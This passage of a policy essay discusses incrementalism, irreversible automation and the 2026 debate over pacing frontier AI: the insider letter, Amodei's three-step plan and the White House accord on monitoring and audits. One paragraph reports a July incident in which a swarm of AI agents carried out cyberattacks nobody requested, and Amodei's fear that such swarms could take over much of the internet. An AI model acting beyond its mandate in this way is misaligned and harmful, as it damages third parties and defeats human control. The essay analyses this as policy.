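Lindblom's argument depends on people being able to correct their mistakes. Thierer's does too, because society can't deal with a problem later if it has become permanent by then. He allows for this by accepting precautions against harms that are likely, immediate and irreversible or catastrophic. But someone has to recognise those harms in advance. When the Post Office introduced Horizon in 1999, an accounting system probably wouldn't have looked irreversible, yet the Post Office still can't run its branches without it.

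Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies whether or not a plan can be reversed. The planner lacks local facts in either case, and a plan made in ignorance is worse if it is irreversible. But his confidence in competition depends on mistakes being corrected, which happens when customers leave and firms fail. An applicant whom the benefits office wrongly refuses can't take her claim to a rival office, and the harm to her isn't reflected in the price the office pays for its software.

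Large companies or governments could capture the rules whether or not mistakes can be corrected. The danger may even be greater when mistakes can't be corrected, because a bad rule with powerful supporters is itself hard to remove.

Small steps can also add up until people can no longer correct them. Suppose an office once had ten caseworkers and may want to return to that number. An experienced caseworker can train one recruit at a time, which takes three months, and each recruit can then train another.

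| Experienced caseworkers left | 9 to 5 | 4 or 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months to get back to ten | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | No one left to teach |

Each departure is a step of the same size, but the last one leaves the office without anyone who can teach the job. After any of the first five, the manager could still restore the old office in three months. If she had followed Lindblom's advice to learn from previous small steps, she would therefore have felt reassured for too long.

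This is a reason for rules that protect the ability to correct mistakes. Hayek himself preferred general rules that people know in advance to orders about particular results, and a rule that every office must be able to stop using its program is closer to a general rule. The watchdogs are a weaker safeguard because they may form too late, a problem Winner described. Lindblom came to share some of this doubt, arguing in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position among the interests that compete to influence policy.

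### Whether drift hides the people who choose

Some historians object that the word "drift" excuses people who knew what they were doing. In *Forces of Production* (1984), David Noble described how American manufacturers automated their machine tools after the Second World War. One method recorded the movements of a skilled machinist as he made a part, then replayed them to make copies. The other, numerical control, followed instructions that engineers and programmers had written away from the machine. Numerical control won, with heavy funding from the US Air Force. Noble argued that managers preferred it partly because it took control of the work from the machinists.

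Numerical control could also cut complicated aircraft parts that machinists could not easily make by hand, so the wish to control workers can't be the whole explanation. But if Noble is even partly right, the machinists' loss of control was intended.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), Winner considered a general form of this objection, that what matters is the social and economic system around a technology. He agreed that people who ignore such forces "have not gotten very far". But he replied that, taken literally, the objection means that technical things don't matter at all, and that identifying the power holders behind a machine explains everything important about it. He had also acknowledged in *Autonomous Technology* that a few people make choices that bind everyone else, but he argued that many such choices can add up to a result that none of those people chose.

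Drift and self-interest call for different remedies. If a harmful result comes from inattention, showing decision-makers where they are heading should change what they do. If they benefit from the result, information won't be enough, and someone else needs the power to stop them. Robodebt was mostly a case of self-interest, because officials knew of the legal doubts and the government was counting on the savings. The benefits office is closer to drift, though the supplier earned money at every stage and the finance director met her budget.

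### The dispute over pace in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the signatories wanted tools to slow AI down if that became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, because competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

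Unlike Winner's sleepwalkers, these employees thought they knew where they were going, and they wanted help to be able to stop. Their companies were in the same position as the two rival firms that both drop human review, so a binding agreement would help them more than information would. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development.

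In a letter dated 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the AI companies to work together and wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the July letter and called for slower progress now. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which could make it advance faster than people can understand or control it. The other was the Hugging Face incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei feared, though he was guessing, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

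Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei wants safety research to catch up with capability, so his plan is a form of differential technological development. In 2023, he thought a slowdown made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He now believes that even an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the danger.

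Hayek would have asked how anyone could know the right speed. The plan would also have rivals agree to limit how fast they compete. Governments normally forbid such agreements, and Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. None of this shows that he is wrong about the risk, but it makes the outside evaluators the most defensible step, because they don't need to know the right speed and they make it harder for a company to misrepresent what it is doing.

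Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research would slow and thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the July attacks, which began while OpenAI was evaluating the agents.

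Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow AI development on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Trump's reason has little to do with Hayek's or Lindblom's arguments. A government that tells its companies to win a race is also steering them, toward faster development.

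On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and let an independent board committee review the results. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models. Baker Botts found no formal means of enforcement, and Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing".

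The value of the audits depends on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter requirements. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor still has an incentive to pick a lenient one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei reported that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He proposed a law based on five principles, including audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that careful work can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic's own racing encourages its rivals to race.

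On 3 December the companies and the White House set dates for parts of the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date.

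The government is meanwhile considering how to apply existing liability laws to AI companies. Liability fits Thierer's approach, since it lets companies act first and makes them pay for any harm afterwards. It works as long as victims can prove the cause, money can repair the damage and the company has enough money to do so. Money might not repair the damage Amodei fears, and the company might not have enough to pay for it. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force created on 4 October will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

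The dispute over pace is about how quickly companies improve their models, and settling it would not determine which decisions people hand to existing models. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered changes to America.gov so that people can find government services through an AI chatbot. Slower development of new models would not stop an agency from closing its telephone line once enough people use the chatbot.
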